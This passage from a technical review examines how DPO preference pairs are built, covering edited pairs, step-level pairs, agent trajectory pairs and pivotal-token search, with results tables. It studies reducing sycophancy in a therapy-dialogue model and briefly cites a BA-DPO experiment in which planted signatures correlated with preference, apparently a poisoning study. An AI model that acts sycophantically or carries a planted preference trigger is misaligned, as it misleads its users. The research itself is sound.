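| Rejected, with guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
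| Rejected, without guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Preferred, with guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Preferred, without guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

Repairing rejected responses worked better than damaging preferred ones, probably because language models learn to write good text and are poor at imitating natural mistakes. The repaired responses scored 0.88 for similarity in meaning to the preferred responses that guided them, while the damaged ones scored 0.73 for similarity to the real rejected responses.

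### Edited pairs against ranked pairs

Yu and colleagues compared their corrections with 2,200 pairs that annotators on another project had ranked for hallucination. A model trained on only 200 corrected pairs hallucinated about as often as one trained on the ranked pairs. That is far less data, but the two datasets came from different projects, so they differ in more than the type of pair. A correction also contains more information than a ranking, because the annotator writes what the model should have said.

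The CLAIR experiment is better controlled. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The first contains the revisions. The second contains pairs of answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The third contains pairs of answers by other models, with existing judgements. For the fourth, "Stronger Preferred", GPT-4 Turbo wrote completely new answers, and the researchers always labelled these as preferred to Llama's.

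They trained Llama with several losses on each dataset and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change in points for the best of 18 checkpoints on the June and August 2024 versions of the test.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | Fine-tuning on preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 | +0.65 / +2.70 |
| Judged, Llama's own answers | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 | +0.65 / +4.20 |
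| Judged, other models' answers | +1.10 / +4.30 | +0.80 / +4.65 | −1.95 / +2.85 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | +2.45 / +5.05 |

With standard DPO, CLAIR did no better than judged pairs of Llama's own answers. It came first only with APO-zero, a loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed to raise the preferred response's probability and lower the rejected one's:

L = −σ(βR⁺) + σ(βR⁻)

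R⁺ and R⁻ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. On held-out pairs, DPO raised both R⁺ and R⁻ in the first steps and then lowered them, which may explain why it did not make good use of the revisions.

Comparing CLAIR with Stronger Preferred is the best test of editing itself. In both datasets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred responses and Llama wrote the rejected ones, but the model scored 5.55 and 8.15 points higher after DPO on CLAIR's revisions than after DPO on Stronger Preferred. Selecting the best checkpoint on the test itself inflates the individual gains. CLAIR with APO-zero still had the largest average gains in the experiment across all 18 checkpoints, at 2.93 and 4.39 points.

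However, the revisions changed much more than a few words. Turning one response in a CLAIR pair into the other took an average of 1,108 single-character changes, compared with 1,258 for two independent answers by Llama. Token overlap was 43% for the CLAIR pairs and 39% for the independent answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' claim that CLAIR has the best contrast "by a wide margin" is true only in comparison with the other two datasets. The experiment therefore tests revision by a strong model more than it tests minimal edits.

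### Separating the pair from the loss

Researchers who train on edited pairs often also change the loss to give the changed words more weight. Yu and colleagues multiply the log-probability of each corrected token by 5 and divide the total by the sum of the weights. In the pens pair, "4" and "8" would have 10/18 of the weight in the correct answer, up from 2/10 in standard DPO.

Weighting the loss made little difference. On 146 prompts about images, the original model gave 109 responses with at least one hallucination. Fine-tuning on a dataset of questions about images reduced the number to 95, standard DPO on the corrected pairs to 84, and the weighted loss to 81. The weights did not change how many responses had invented objects, and slightly more responses had wrong numbers.

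BMC sets the weights according to the model's confidence. After finding the changed tokens by edit distance, Jiang and colleagues give each of them the weight

λ = 1 + min(1/p, δ)

where p is the token's current probability and δ is a limit, which worked best at about 3. All other tokens have a weight of 1. With the probabilities from the toy model, "4" would have a weight of 3, "3" a weight of 3.5, and the two prices 2.25 each. The formula favours the start of a mistake. Jiang and colleagues observed that models usually give the first token of a wrong passage a low probability and the following tokens higher ones, because those tokens fit the mistake.

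They also tested the new pairs and the new loss separately:

| Pairs and loss | Questions | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, standard DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| Original pairs, weighted loss | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| Edited pairs, standard DPO | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Edited pairs, weighted loss | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 18.1 |

The first two columns are for Llama 2 7B and the last two for Llama 3 8B. The edited pairs contributed more than the weights on every test except Arena-Hard, where they lowered the score. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain from edited pairs alone appears only after the correction for length. Without it, their win rate was 14.4%, against 14.8% for standard DPO. The judge liked the replies about as often as those from standard DPO, although they were 26% shorter.

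Part of the gain from editing may come from the editor's skill, since Jiang and colleagues had no control like Stronger Preferred. Using Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4 as the editor lowered the results by at most 0.6 points, but Llama 3 70B is also far more capable than the models being trained. This objection is weaker for question answering and mathematics, where the original preferred responses were reference solutions.

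Their results also suggest that closer pairs are not always better. They sorted 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance and trained a model on each with standard DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 score was lowest for the closest group (7.7), highest for the third-closest (10.5), and 7.9 for the most distant. Editing the pairs then raised the scores of the four closest groups by 1.4 to 4.3 points but barely changed the average size of the gradient, which went from 3.31 to 3.47 in the closest group. If editing reduces noise, it must do so by changing the direction of the gradients.

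Overlap alone did not help either. When the researchers created rejected responses by having the model continue the openings of preferred ones, the results were slightly worse than with ordinary pairs.

### Reducing sycophancy in clinical dialogue

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) use edited pairs to train models to play the therapist in Chinese dialogues with autistic children. If a child says that excavators have wings, the therapist should avoid praise, repeat or simplify the question, and offer help. A sycophantic model agrees with the mistake or follows the child to another subject.

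To build the pairs, GPT-4.1 replaced the child's last reply in a real dialogue with a factual error or an evasive answer. A model already fine-tuned on therapy dialogues then responded. If its response was sycophantic, GPT-4.1 corrected it with as few changes as possible. If it was appropriate, GPT-4.1 made it sycophantic. One response in every pair was therefore the model's own text. After an expert discarded unsuitable examples, 912 pairs remained for training and 182 for testing.

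The TD-DPO loss reweights tokens only in the rejected response, counting changed tokens double and shared tokens half. The table gives the percentage of the 182 test dialogues in which a human expert found no sycophancy. The last two columns give Qwen's average reply length and the share of its four-word sequences that repeated earlier ones.

| Training | Llama 3 Chinese 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens per reply | Repetition |
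|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 60.4% | 64.8% | 57.1% | 9.5 | 0.98% |
| DPO | 79.7% | 81.3% | 87.9% | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| SimPO | 85.2% | 84.6% | 79.1% | 7.9 | 0.36% |
| TD-DPO | 89.0% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 7.8 | 0.33% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of each response. All three preference losses reduced sycophancy, but DPO also made Qwen repetitive. In one example, Qwen corrected the claim about excavators and then repeated "What type of machine is it?" many times. It had become less likely to end a reply at the right point.

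Lai and colleagues blame updates to the shared text. They tested this explanation by applying the same weights to only the rejected response, only the preferred response, or both. When the weights apply to only one response, the gradients on a shared opening no longer cancel, as in DPO-Shift. Here, half of the unweighted response's gradient on that opening remains.

| Weighted response | Remaining push on a shared opening | Replies without sycophancy | Tokens per reply |
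|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | upward | 92.3% | 7.8 |
| Both | none | 90.1% | 11.0 |
| Preferred | downward | 80.8% | 17.2 |

These percentages are based on GPT-4.1's judgements. They suggest that TD-DPO's success comes partly from making the shared text more probable, much as further fine-tuning on the preferred response would. When the researchers completely removed shared tokens from the loss, the rate was 87.9%, only about one point above standard DPO, but the repetition largely disappeared.

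They also isolated the effect of the pairs by removing the instruction to make minimal edits. For Qwen, the share of replies without sycophancy, again judged by GPT-4.1, was:

| Loss | Free rewriting | Minimal edits |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| TD-DPO | 87.9% | 92.3% |

Minimal edits helped with all eight losses tested, by between 1.1 and 5.0 points. This consistency is encouraging, although a gain of 2.7 points amounts to only five of the 182 replies. Unlike in RLHF-V and BMC, changing the loss mattered slightly more than changing the pairs. Free rewriting also made the preferred responses about 40% longer, which may have contributed to the difference.

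GPT-4o marked the sycophantic part of 503 responses, and it covered 43% of their characters on average, so an edit could involve much more than a few words. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 32B, a smaller open model, overlapped more than those from GPT-4.1, but training on them worked less well, with a rate of 85.7% compared with 92.3%. The quality of the correction probably mattered more than the number of words it left unchanged. The whole evaluation was offline, and Lai and colleagues do not claim that their model is ready for clinical use.

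### Contrast and the quality of the preferred response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO depends mainly on how good the preferred responses are. They use "contrast" to mean the gap between two responses' scores from a reward model, whereas advocates of editing use it to mean closeness in wording. An edited pair can have high contrast in both senses if changing one digit turns a wrong answer into a right one.

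They collected five responses of different quality for each UltraFeedback prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on various combinations. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred response was always the best one, making the rejected response worse raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. They also tested the effect of the quality gap alone by keeping the preferred responses identical. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 on the reward model's scale added 1.4 points to the score, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another comparison added 0.8.

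This is good news for edited pairs, because a small gap in quality costs little if the preferred response is good. But the experiments do not vary closeness in wording, and the theory behind them excludes it. Pan and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ [ π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) ]^(1/β) × π_ref(y | x)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses to the prompt. The proof assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent. Shuffling the rejected responses to a prompt among its pairs would then make no difference, whereas editing works by matching each response with its own correction.

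Another of their results helps explain what the match does. DPO comes close to fine-tuning on the preferred responses when β is small and the rejected responses are fresh samples from the model in training, because the gradients from a model's own samples cancel out on average. If a token has a probability of 0.9, for example, its logit is pushed up by 0.1 each of the nine times in ten that it is sampled, and down by 0.9 the other time. The same cancellation occurs in edited pairs whose rejected responses come from the model, at the first step, when every margin is zero. Averaged over many pairs, the update then points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the corrections. Subtracting the original response's gradient removes much of the noise from the text that the editor left unchanged.

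The equivalence ends once the model has changed and the stored responses are no longer typical of what it writes. Pan and colleagues kept sampling new rejected responses and found that DPO and fine-tuning scored similarly on AlpacaEval 2, at 37.6 and 35.8. Lai and colleagues used stored pairs and found a large difference. For Qwen, 68.1% of replies were free of sycophancy after fine-tuning on the preferred responses, compared with 86.8% after DPO. The rejected responses therefore matter a lot when the aim is to remove a particular fault.

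The CLAIR results show a trade-off between contrast and quality. Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's new answers gave gains of 2.45 and 5.05 points, compared with 0.65 and 2.70 for fine-tuning on its revisions. The new answers were therefore better examples to imitate, presumably because a revision keeps the structure and limits of the weaker answer. With DPO, the revisions worked better and the new answers made the model worse, perhaps because every pair contrasted GPT-4 Turbo's style with Llama's. The Olmo 3 pairs also contrasted a strong model's response with a weak model's and still improved the model being trained, but neither response came from that model.

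### What edited text loses

A model is usually unlikely to write the corrected text itself. In the CLAIR data, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that Llama initially assigned a high probability to the rejected responses and a low one to the revisions. DPO measures only the change since the start of training, so it can reach a large margin without reversing this order. If a revision starts out 1,000 times less probable than the rejected response and training improves its odds by a factor of 81, it is still about 12 times less probable. In their experiment, the rejected responses remained more probable than the revisions even after the margins had become positive.

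Using the model's own text as the rejected response preserves some of the connection between the data and the model being trained. Pan and colleagues added pairs with such rejected responses to an ordinary dataset. When these pairs made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were worse. CLAIR and RLHF-V have this advantage because the response they edit comes from the model being trained. BMC lacks it on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote both original responses.

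Editors also introduce their own patterns into the pairs. A reviser that adds a helpful detail to every response teaches the model to write more, whatever the details are about. In the therapy pairs, the preferred responses averaged 16 characters and the rejected ones 13, so length still correlated with the label. DPO on CLAIR pairs lengthened Llama's replies by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for DPO on judged pairs of its own answers.

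*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives a DPO formula that leaves out the text after the edit. It compares only the faulty passage with its replacement, both after the same prefix. For the pens answer, it would compare "4" with "3" and leave out the rest of the sentence. The paper instead trains on the replacements with an ordinary fine-tuning loss and leaves a systematic comparison with DPO to future work.

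## Pairs that share a prefix and split at a reasoning step

An edited pair needs someone to write the correction. If a solution consists of separate steps, a developer can instead have the model try again from the point just before the mistake. This produces a step pair, in which both continuations start from the same correct prefix.

Suppose a model answers the pens question like this:

- Step 1: "12 pens make 4 packs."
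- Step 2: "Each pack costs £2, so the total is £6."
- Step 3: "The answer is £6."

The first error is in step 2. The developer gives the model the question and step 1 again, samples new continuations, and finds one that begins "Four packs at £2 each cost £8." This sentence becomes the preferred completion, and the original step 2 becomes the rejected one.

Because the shared prefix cancels, the developer can treat it as part of the prompt and use the ordinary DPO loss. The developer still has to decide where the completions end. If they run to the end of both solutions, DPO penalises "The answer is £6", even though it follows correctly from the earlier mistake. Ending the completions with the step excludes that sentence from training.

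Some gradient noise remains either way, because the model wrote a new step whose wording differs from the old step's from the first word. In the toy model of gradient noise, reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 would take about 540 pairs if the two steps have 30 tokens each, compared with 1,800 pairs if there are 200 irrelevant tokens.

### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Step-DPO* that whole-response DPO does little for long mathematical solutions because most wrong solutions begin correctly and go wrong midway. Rejecting the whole solution also rejects its correct opening. This effect should partly cancel over many pairs, since correct solutions contain similar openings, but a small dataset may not have enough of them.

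To build their pairs, Lai and colleagues have the model solve problems with known answers in numbered steps, and keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer. A person or GPT-4 reads each of these from the start and stops at the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected completion. The model then samples several continuations from the correct steps before it, so nobody has to write a correction. They discard the continuations that reach a wrong answer and use the first step of a remaining one as the preferred completion. A continuation can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so a person or GPT-4 may also check the preferred step.

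The loss covers only the two steps where the pair differs. The dataset has about 10,000 pairs, and the larger models train on it for four epochs, or a little over 300 updates. Lai and colleagues set β to 0.4 or 0.5, so a short step needs a much smaller margin than it would at β = 0.1.

They compared the method with ordinary DPO on two models they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. The scores are accuracy on MATH, a test of 5,000 competition-style problems.

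| Training | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| DPO, 5,000 examples | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Step-DPO, 5,000 examples | 55.8% | 64.1% |
| Step-DPO, 10,000 examples | 55.8% | 64.7% |

On the 7B model, Step-DPO leads DPO by 40 problems out of 5,000, about the size of the chance error in a single score. On the 72B model it leads by 80, which is harder to attribute to chance. Larger models generally gained more from the full dataset. A 32B model gained 2.0 points and Llama 3 70B gained 2.6. Qwen2 72B Instruct, which had already had preference training, rose from 69.4% to 70.8%. On the 30 AIME competition problems, Qwen2 72B Instruct fell from five correct to four, while the fine-tuned 72B model rose from one to three.

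The comparison changes several things at once. Step-DPO moves the split to the error, drops all text after the wrong step, and uses GPT-4's reading of every wrong solution. Training on the same solutions from the split to the end would have shown how much the dropped text matters.

The source of the preferred step also matters. The 7B model reached 55.1% when GPT-4 corrected the wrong steps and 55.8% when the model wrote the preferred steps itself. The result with GPT-4's corrections is almost the same as with whole-response DPO, so for this model the source mattered about as much as the granularity. Lai and colleagues explain that the model gives GPT-4's wording a much lower probability and has trouble learning to raise it. The CLAIR revisions had a similar problem.

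The main drawback is that GPT-4 or a human must read each solution to find the first wrong step. If GPT-4 stops a step too early, the pair penalises a correct step, and if it stops too late, the shared prefix contains the error. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues criticise Step-DPO for relying on these readers and for ignoring every step except the first wrong one. They train a separate model to score all the steps and use those scores in the loss. *CPL* (2024) accepts that looking for the first error may give more accurate preferences, but objects that this explores too little of the space of possible solutions.

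### Starting errors at a chosen step

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, avoid searching for an error by starting from a correct solution. They cut it after a randomly chosen step and sample continuations from the model until one reaches a wrong answer. The original ending is the preferred completion, and the wrong continuation is the rejected one.

To make mistakes more likely, they raise the sampling temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.4 changes these to 0.83 and 0.17. Jumping straight to a high temperature produced garbled text, so they start at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4.

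This construction needs only the final answers, so it takes little work beyond sampling. Lu and colleagues checked the preferred side by reading 87 solutions that reached the right answer, and found errors in two of the 369 steps. The rejected side is weaker, because a wrong answer shows that the model made a mistake somewhere after the cut, but not necessarily in the next step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every new step has a 30% chance of an error, that any error leads to a wrong answer, and that five steps remain. The first error then occurs directly after the cut in only 36% of the rejected solutions. In the others, DPO trains against at least one correct step, because the loss covers everything from the cut to the end.

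The temperature also makes unusual word choices more common in the rejected text, whether or not they relate to the mathematics, so training on these pairs biases the gradient against them. Ren and Sutherland expect the squeezing effect to be strongest for such improbable rejected tokens.

Lu and colleagues add about 13,000 ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to these pairs to teach the general form of a solution. They report that training on the mixture consistently beat ordinary DPO on three 7B models. A 20B model trained this way scored 88.5% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and 58.1% on MATH.

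They also coloured the tokens of two wrong solutions by their implicit rewards. One solution renders "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4). The colouring highlighted this expression for the model trained on their pairs but not for the model trained with ordinary DPO. These are two selected examples, and the captions are puzzling because they describe darker tokens as having higher rewards, although an error should have a low reward.

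### Scoring branches by their outcomes

A developer can also find step pairs by building a tree of possible solutions. From a partial solution, the model samples several possible next steps. It completes each one many times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. A high-scoring step and a low-scoring one from the same branching point form a pair. The most common version is Monte Carlo tree search, which samples more from promising branches and updates the scores of earlier steps as results come in. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes variants that replace some or all of the completions with a model's judgement. In MCTS-DPO, the model evaluates its own steps, so its errors can enter the labels.

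*GPO* (2025) relates such pairs to reinforcement learning. If the preference between two next steps depends on their advantages (the changes in expected reward that they cause), the model that minimises the step-level DPO loss imitates the reference model's steps, weighting each by exp(advantage/β). At β = 0.5, a step that raises the success rate by 0.4 gets a weight of 2.2, and one that lowers it by 0.4 gets 0.45. In one comparison, this approach beat standard DPO on all seven scores, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. The largest gain, from 20.00 to 26.67, would amount to two more correct answers out of 30.

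DPO does not account for how strong a preference is, so *CPL* adds the estimated advantages to the loss. *TPO* (2024) trains on a ranking of many branches instead of separate pairs, and adjusts each step's reward according to how closely the compared steps are related.

The number of completions a tree needs grows quickly. With ten branching points, four candidate steps at each point and five completions per step, one problem takes 200 completions. The labels are still unreliable. If one step leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, comparing five completions of each ranks the steps in the wrong order in 17% of cases and produces a tie in another 20%. Among the pairs without a tie, about one label in five is wrong.

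More completions reduce this error, but the score still measures how well a particular model does after the step, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step that the model usually corrects later can score higher than a correct step that leads into difficult algebra. The search for pivotal tokens has the same limitation.

| Construction | Where the split comes from | Main cost | Main source of wrong labels |
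|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | a reader finds the first wrong step | reading wrong solutions | misplaced errors, lucky preferred steps |
| Step-Controlled DPO | a random cut in a correct solution | sampling until an answer is wrong | errors that begin after the next step |
| Tree search | any branching point | many completions per step | too few completions |

### Strategy and execution

A pair that splits midway through a solution can teach little about how to approach the problem, because the shared prefix usually already includes the choice of approach. For the pens question, one strategy is to count the packs and another is to work out the price of one pen. Both can lead to the right answer, and an arithmetic mistake can make either fail.

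Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, separate learning to choose a strategy from learning to carry it out. They warn that comparing a poor strategy carried out well with a good strategy carried out badly does not show whether the model should change its strategy or its execution. They prompted a model to solve each of 450 mathematics problems eight times, using a different strategy each time, such as working backwards. A 7B judge model scored every solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. These scores had a correlation of 0.85 with actual correctness.

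In the first of two training phases, the best solution to each problem is the preferred response in seven pairs, one for each of the other strategies, which gives 3,150 pairs. The second phase uses 2,680 pairs in which both solutions follow the same strategy. Mohsin and colleagues made most of these by having the base model repair solutions that had scored below 0.4, and kept a repair only if it raised the score. Both phases use pairs of complete solutions, and the second-phase pairs, which target execution, resemble edited pairs. The pairs in both phases are finer than ordinary pairs because each is meant to isolate one decision.

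Across seven models, the rate of choosing the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%. Scores on problems like those in training rose by at most 6.6 points. The smaller gain suggests that choosing the best strategy often makes no difference to the final result. Mohsin and colleagues also report that adding step-level supervision to their method produced further gains, which fits the idea that the two kinds of pair teach different things.

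Some details of the paper are less convincing. It reports an average gap of 0.295 between the best and worst scores for a problem, but 0.35 within the strategy pairs. The second figure cannot exceed the first if both describe the same solutions. The proof that DPO recovers the judge's scores assumes that a solution ahead by 0.35 wins only 59% of comparisons, but in the paper's dataset the higher-scoring solution always wins, so minimising the loss would require an unlimited margin.

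### Pairs for agents

An agent is a model that acts over many turns. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results. A developer can compare single actions, short groups of actions or complete trajectories. An early action may matter only much later in the trajectory.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, combine all of these in Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL). They fine-tune a model on successful trajectories by GPT-4o, and this model becomes the reference. It then produces the rejected side of three kinds of pair:

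- Trajectory pairs compare a complete GPT-4o trajectory with a less successful one by the reference model.
- Step pairs start from a point in the GPT-4o trajectory. The reference model chooses a different action there and carries on to the end, and the loss covers everything from that action on.
- Group pairs start from the same kind of point but compare only a few actions, such as going to the sink and washing an apple. The reference model writes the same number of actions, and the loss ignores what follows.

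Gao and colleagues describe the group as the middle level, between the trajectory and the single action. That order holds for the decision each pair is about, but group pairs have the least text in the loss, because a step pair runs from that step to the end of the task.

A group's score is the average result of completing the task five times from the point where the group ends. These scores determine which pairs are kept and the order in which the model trains on them. The model starts with short groups that differ clearly in score, and moves on to longer groups and closer comparisons later. The group loss is added to the trajectory loss, the step loss and a fine-tuning loss on GPT-4o's actions.

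They tested HPL on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), an imitation shopping site (WebShop) and database questions (InterCode-SQL). The table gives averages over these tests and three training runs for two Qwen 2.5 models.

| Method | Pairs | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO | trajectories | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR | steps | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | all three kinds | 56.7 | 66.3 |
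| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | all three kinds | 59.4 | 67.3 |

On these tasks, moving the split to a single action brought almost no improvement by itself. The step-based and trajectory-based methods differed by 0.1 and 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. For the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, generating the step data took about 750,000 model calls, compared with 30,000 for the trajectories.

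HPL's gains are larger, but they come mostly from ALFWorld. On ALFWorld's household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the 7B model succeeded 84.1% of the time, against 78.1% for IPR. On WebShop, its average reward rose only from 62.0 to 63.0. The best way to form groups is unclear. Cutting each trajectory into three equal parts scored 1.7 points higher than using groups of three actions on the smaller model, but 1.1 points lower on the larger one.

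The order of training explains part of the improvement. Without it, the 7B model's average fell from 67.8 to 65.3, still above IPR, and the 1.5B model's average fell from 58.7 to 57.6. On the 1.5B model, ordering the groups by length alone was no better than using no order.

In another ablation on the 7B model, removing the group loss reduced performance more on every benchmark than removing either of the other preference losses. But the training order applies only to group pairs, so this ablation removed the order as well. Gao and colleagues write that HPL reuses the same interaction data as the simpler methods, although they report around 200,000 additional model calls for the groups. With all three kinds of pair, HPL would need about a million calls on ALFWorld.

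### The bias-variance argument for action groups

Gao and colleagues support the middle level with a proof. They use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less: a reward that arrives k actions later is multiplied by γᵏ. If a pair compares only k actions, it leaves out everything after them, and the resulting bias in the loss is at most

2β × R_max × γᵏ / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward. Longer groups make this limit smaller. As for variance, a trajectory of T actions yields only one trajectory pair but about T/k groups. More pairs give a steadier average, so the proof concludes that the variance of the group loss is at most k/T times that of the trajectory loss. A moderate k should therefore give little bias and much less variance.

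The bias limit is useful only if γ is well below 1. But in all three of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the reward arrives at the very end, and they say that γ should be close to 1. The table shows how long a group must be to keep the limit below 0.1, with their β of 0.3 and a maximum reward of 1.

| Discount factor γ | Actions needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 637 |

ALFWorld allows at most 30 turns, and the other two tasks allow 10. Groups of three actions would satisfy the limit only if a reward five actions later were discounted to less than 2% of its value. At γ = 0.9, the limit for such groups is 4.4, more than six times the DPO loss at the start of training.

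More fundamentally, the proof analyses a different comparison from the one HPL makes. The proof's comparison ignores future rewards. In these tasks, every group before the final action has a reward of zero, so such a comparison would find no difference between most groups. In practice, HPL scores groups by completing the task, which takes future rewards into account.

The variance result treats groups from the same trajectory as independent, although they share a room and a task, and each begins where the last one ended. If ten groups had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average would have 37% of the variance of a single group, where the proof assumes 10%. The bounds in the proof also do not support the claim that groups have less variance than steps as well. They are upper bounds, so they cannot show that the variance of steps is large, and they shrink at least as fast for steps as for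 groups when the number of trajectories or their length grows.

Gao and colleagues also argue informally that scores based on a few completions are too noisy for single actions. But five completions are equally noisy whether they start after one action or after three. Groups can still help if three good actions change the chance of success more than one does, because a larger difference is easier to detect at the same noise level. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

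Researchers also disagree about whether trajectory-level signals are more stable. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, states that trajectory-level estimates have higher bias and variance because they compare only eight trajectories at a time, while step-level estimates usually draw on more samples. It estimates advantages rather than DPO losses, so it does not directly contradict the proof, but it shows that the result depends on how many comparisons each level provides.

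### Recovering from a mistake

In Step-DPO, the shared prefix is always correct and the loss covers only the next step. The model learns to avoid a wrong step such as "so the total is £6" but isn't trained on what to do after writing one. A model that still makes occasional mistakes might therefore be worse at noticing them.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of an error, and the model repairs 30% of its errors. It would then reach the right answer 70% of the time. If training cuts the error rate to 4% without changing the repair rate, success rises to 75%. But if training also lowers the repair rate to 10%, success is only 69%, which cancels the benefit of making fewer errors.

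Step-DPO raised accuracy on MATH, so any loss of the ability to recover from errors was smaller than the gain from other changes. This result is weak evidence about long tasks, where a model has more opportunities to go wrong. A direct test would give a model solutions that already contain an error and measure how often it still reaches the right answer, before and after training on step pairs. A literature search found no such experiment.

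Step-Controlled DPO may go further and discourage models from correcting their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues want every preferred step to be correct, so they drop solutions from the preferred side if they contain strings such as "error" or "apologies". They describe no such filter for the rejected side. A solution containing one of these strings is therefore dropped if its final answer is correct, but can become a rejected response if the answer is wrong. Words that signal self-correction would then correlate with rejection, much as the planted signatures correlated with preference in the BA-DPO experiment.

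In one trajectory that Gao and colleagues print, an agent trained with IPR failed to recover from a mistake. It had to put a cooled mug in a cabinet, but it forgot to cool the mug before putting it away, declared the task complete and spent its remaining turns on commands that did nothing. The agent trained with HPL cooled the mug the first time, so the example shows that it avoided the mistake, not that it can recover from one. The shared prefixes in HPL come from successful GPT-4o trajectories, and the method has no special provision for bad situations.

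Models can often repair their own work when asked. Mohsin and colleagues asked the base model to fix its own flawed solutions, and 87.8% of the attempts succeeded within three rounds, according to the judge model. However, the resulting pairs compare a repaired solution with the original, so they train the model to write the repaired version from the start rather than to stop halfway and correct itself.

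Whole-response pairs do not automatically solve this problem, because if every preferred solution is free of errors, text written after an error appears only on the rejected side. To teach recovery, the preferred completion has to begin after the mistake. For example, if the shared prefix ends with "12 pens make 3 packs", the preferred completion could be "That is wrong: 12 divided by 3 is 4" and the rejected one could be "so the total is £6". Tree search can produce such pairs if the developer also branches from wrong steps, since some continuations will reach the right answer and others will not.

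## Single-token pairs at the point of divergence

A step pair leaves dozens of tokens in the loss, most of them unrelated to the mistake. A single-token pair, such as "4" preferred over "3" after "12 pens make", leaves only two, with no later text to add noise.

The hard part is finding positions where one token matters. Developers have found them by sampling many continuations to see which tokens change the outcome, and by searching a model's output for tokens that begin an unwanted phrase.

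### Pivotal token search

Abdin and colleagues took the sampling approach for Phi-4. They used rollouts to estimate the success probability, which is the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from a given point in a response. They checked each rollout automatically, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. A pivotal token is one that changes the success probability by at least a chosen threshold.

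Sampling rollouts after every token would be slow, so the search narrows down the position by repeated splitting:

1. Take a segment, at first the whole response, and compare the success probability before and after it.
2. If the change is below the threshold, drop the segment.
3. If the change reaches the threshold and the segment has more than one token, split it in two and return to step 1 with each part.
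4. If the segment is a single token, keep it as pivotal.

The text before the pivotal token becomes the prompt of a preference pair. A next token that raises the success probability is the preferred completion, and one that lowers it is the rejected completion. Abdin and colleagues found it effective to take both tokens from rollouts already sampled at that point.

Suppose the model answers the pens question with "12 pens make 4 packs, so £8." The invented success probability is 0.4 until the model writes "4", then 0.8 until it writes "8", and then 1. With a threshold of 0.3 and splits as near the middle as possible, the search runs like this:

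| Segment | Success before → after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all ten tokens | 0.4 → 1.0 | split |
| "12 pens make 4 packs" | 0.4 → 0.8 | split |
| ", so £8." | 0.8 → 1.0 | drop |
| "12 pens" | 0.4 → 0.4 | drop |
| "make 4 packs" | 0.4 → 0.8 | split |
| "make" | 0.4 → 0.4 | drop |
| "4 packs" | 0.4 → 0.8 | split |
| "4" | 0.4 → 0.8 | keep |
| "packs" | 0.8 → 0.8 | drop |

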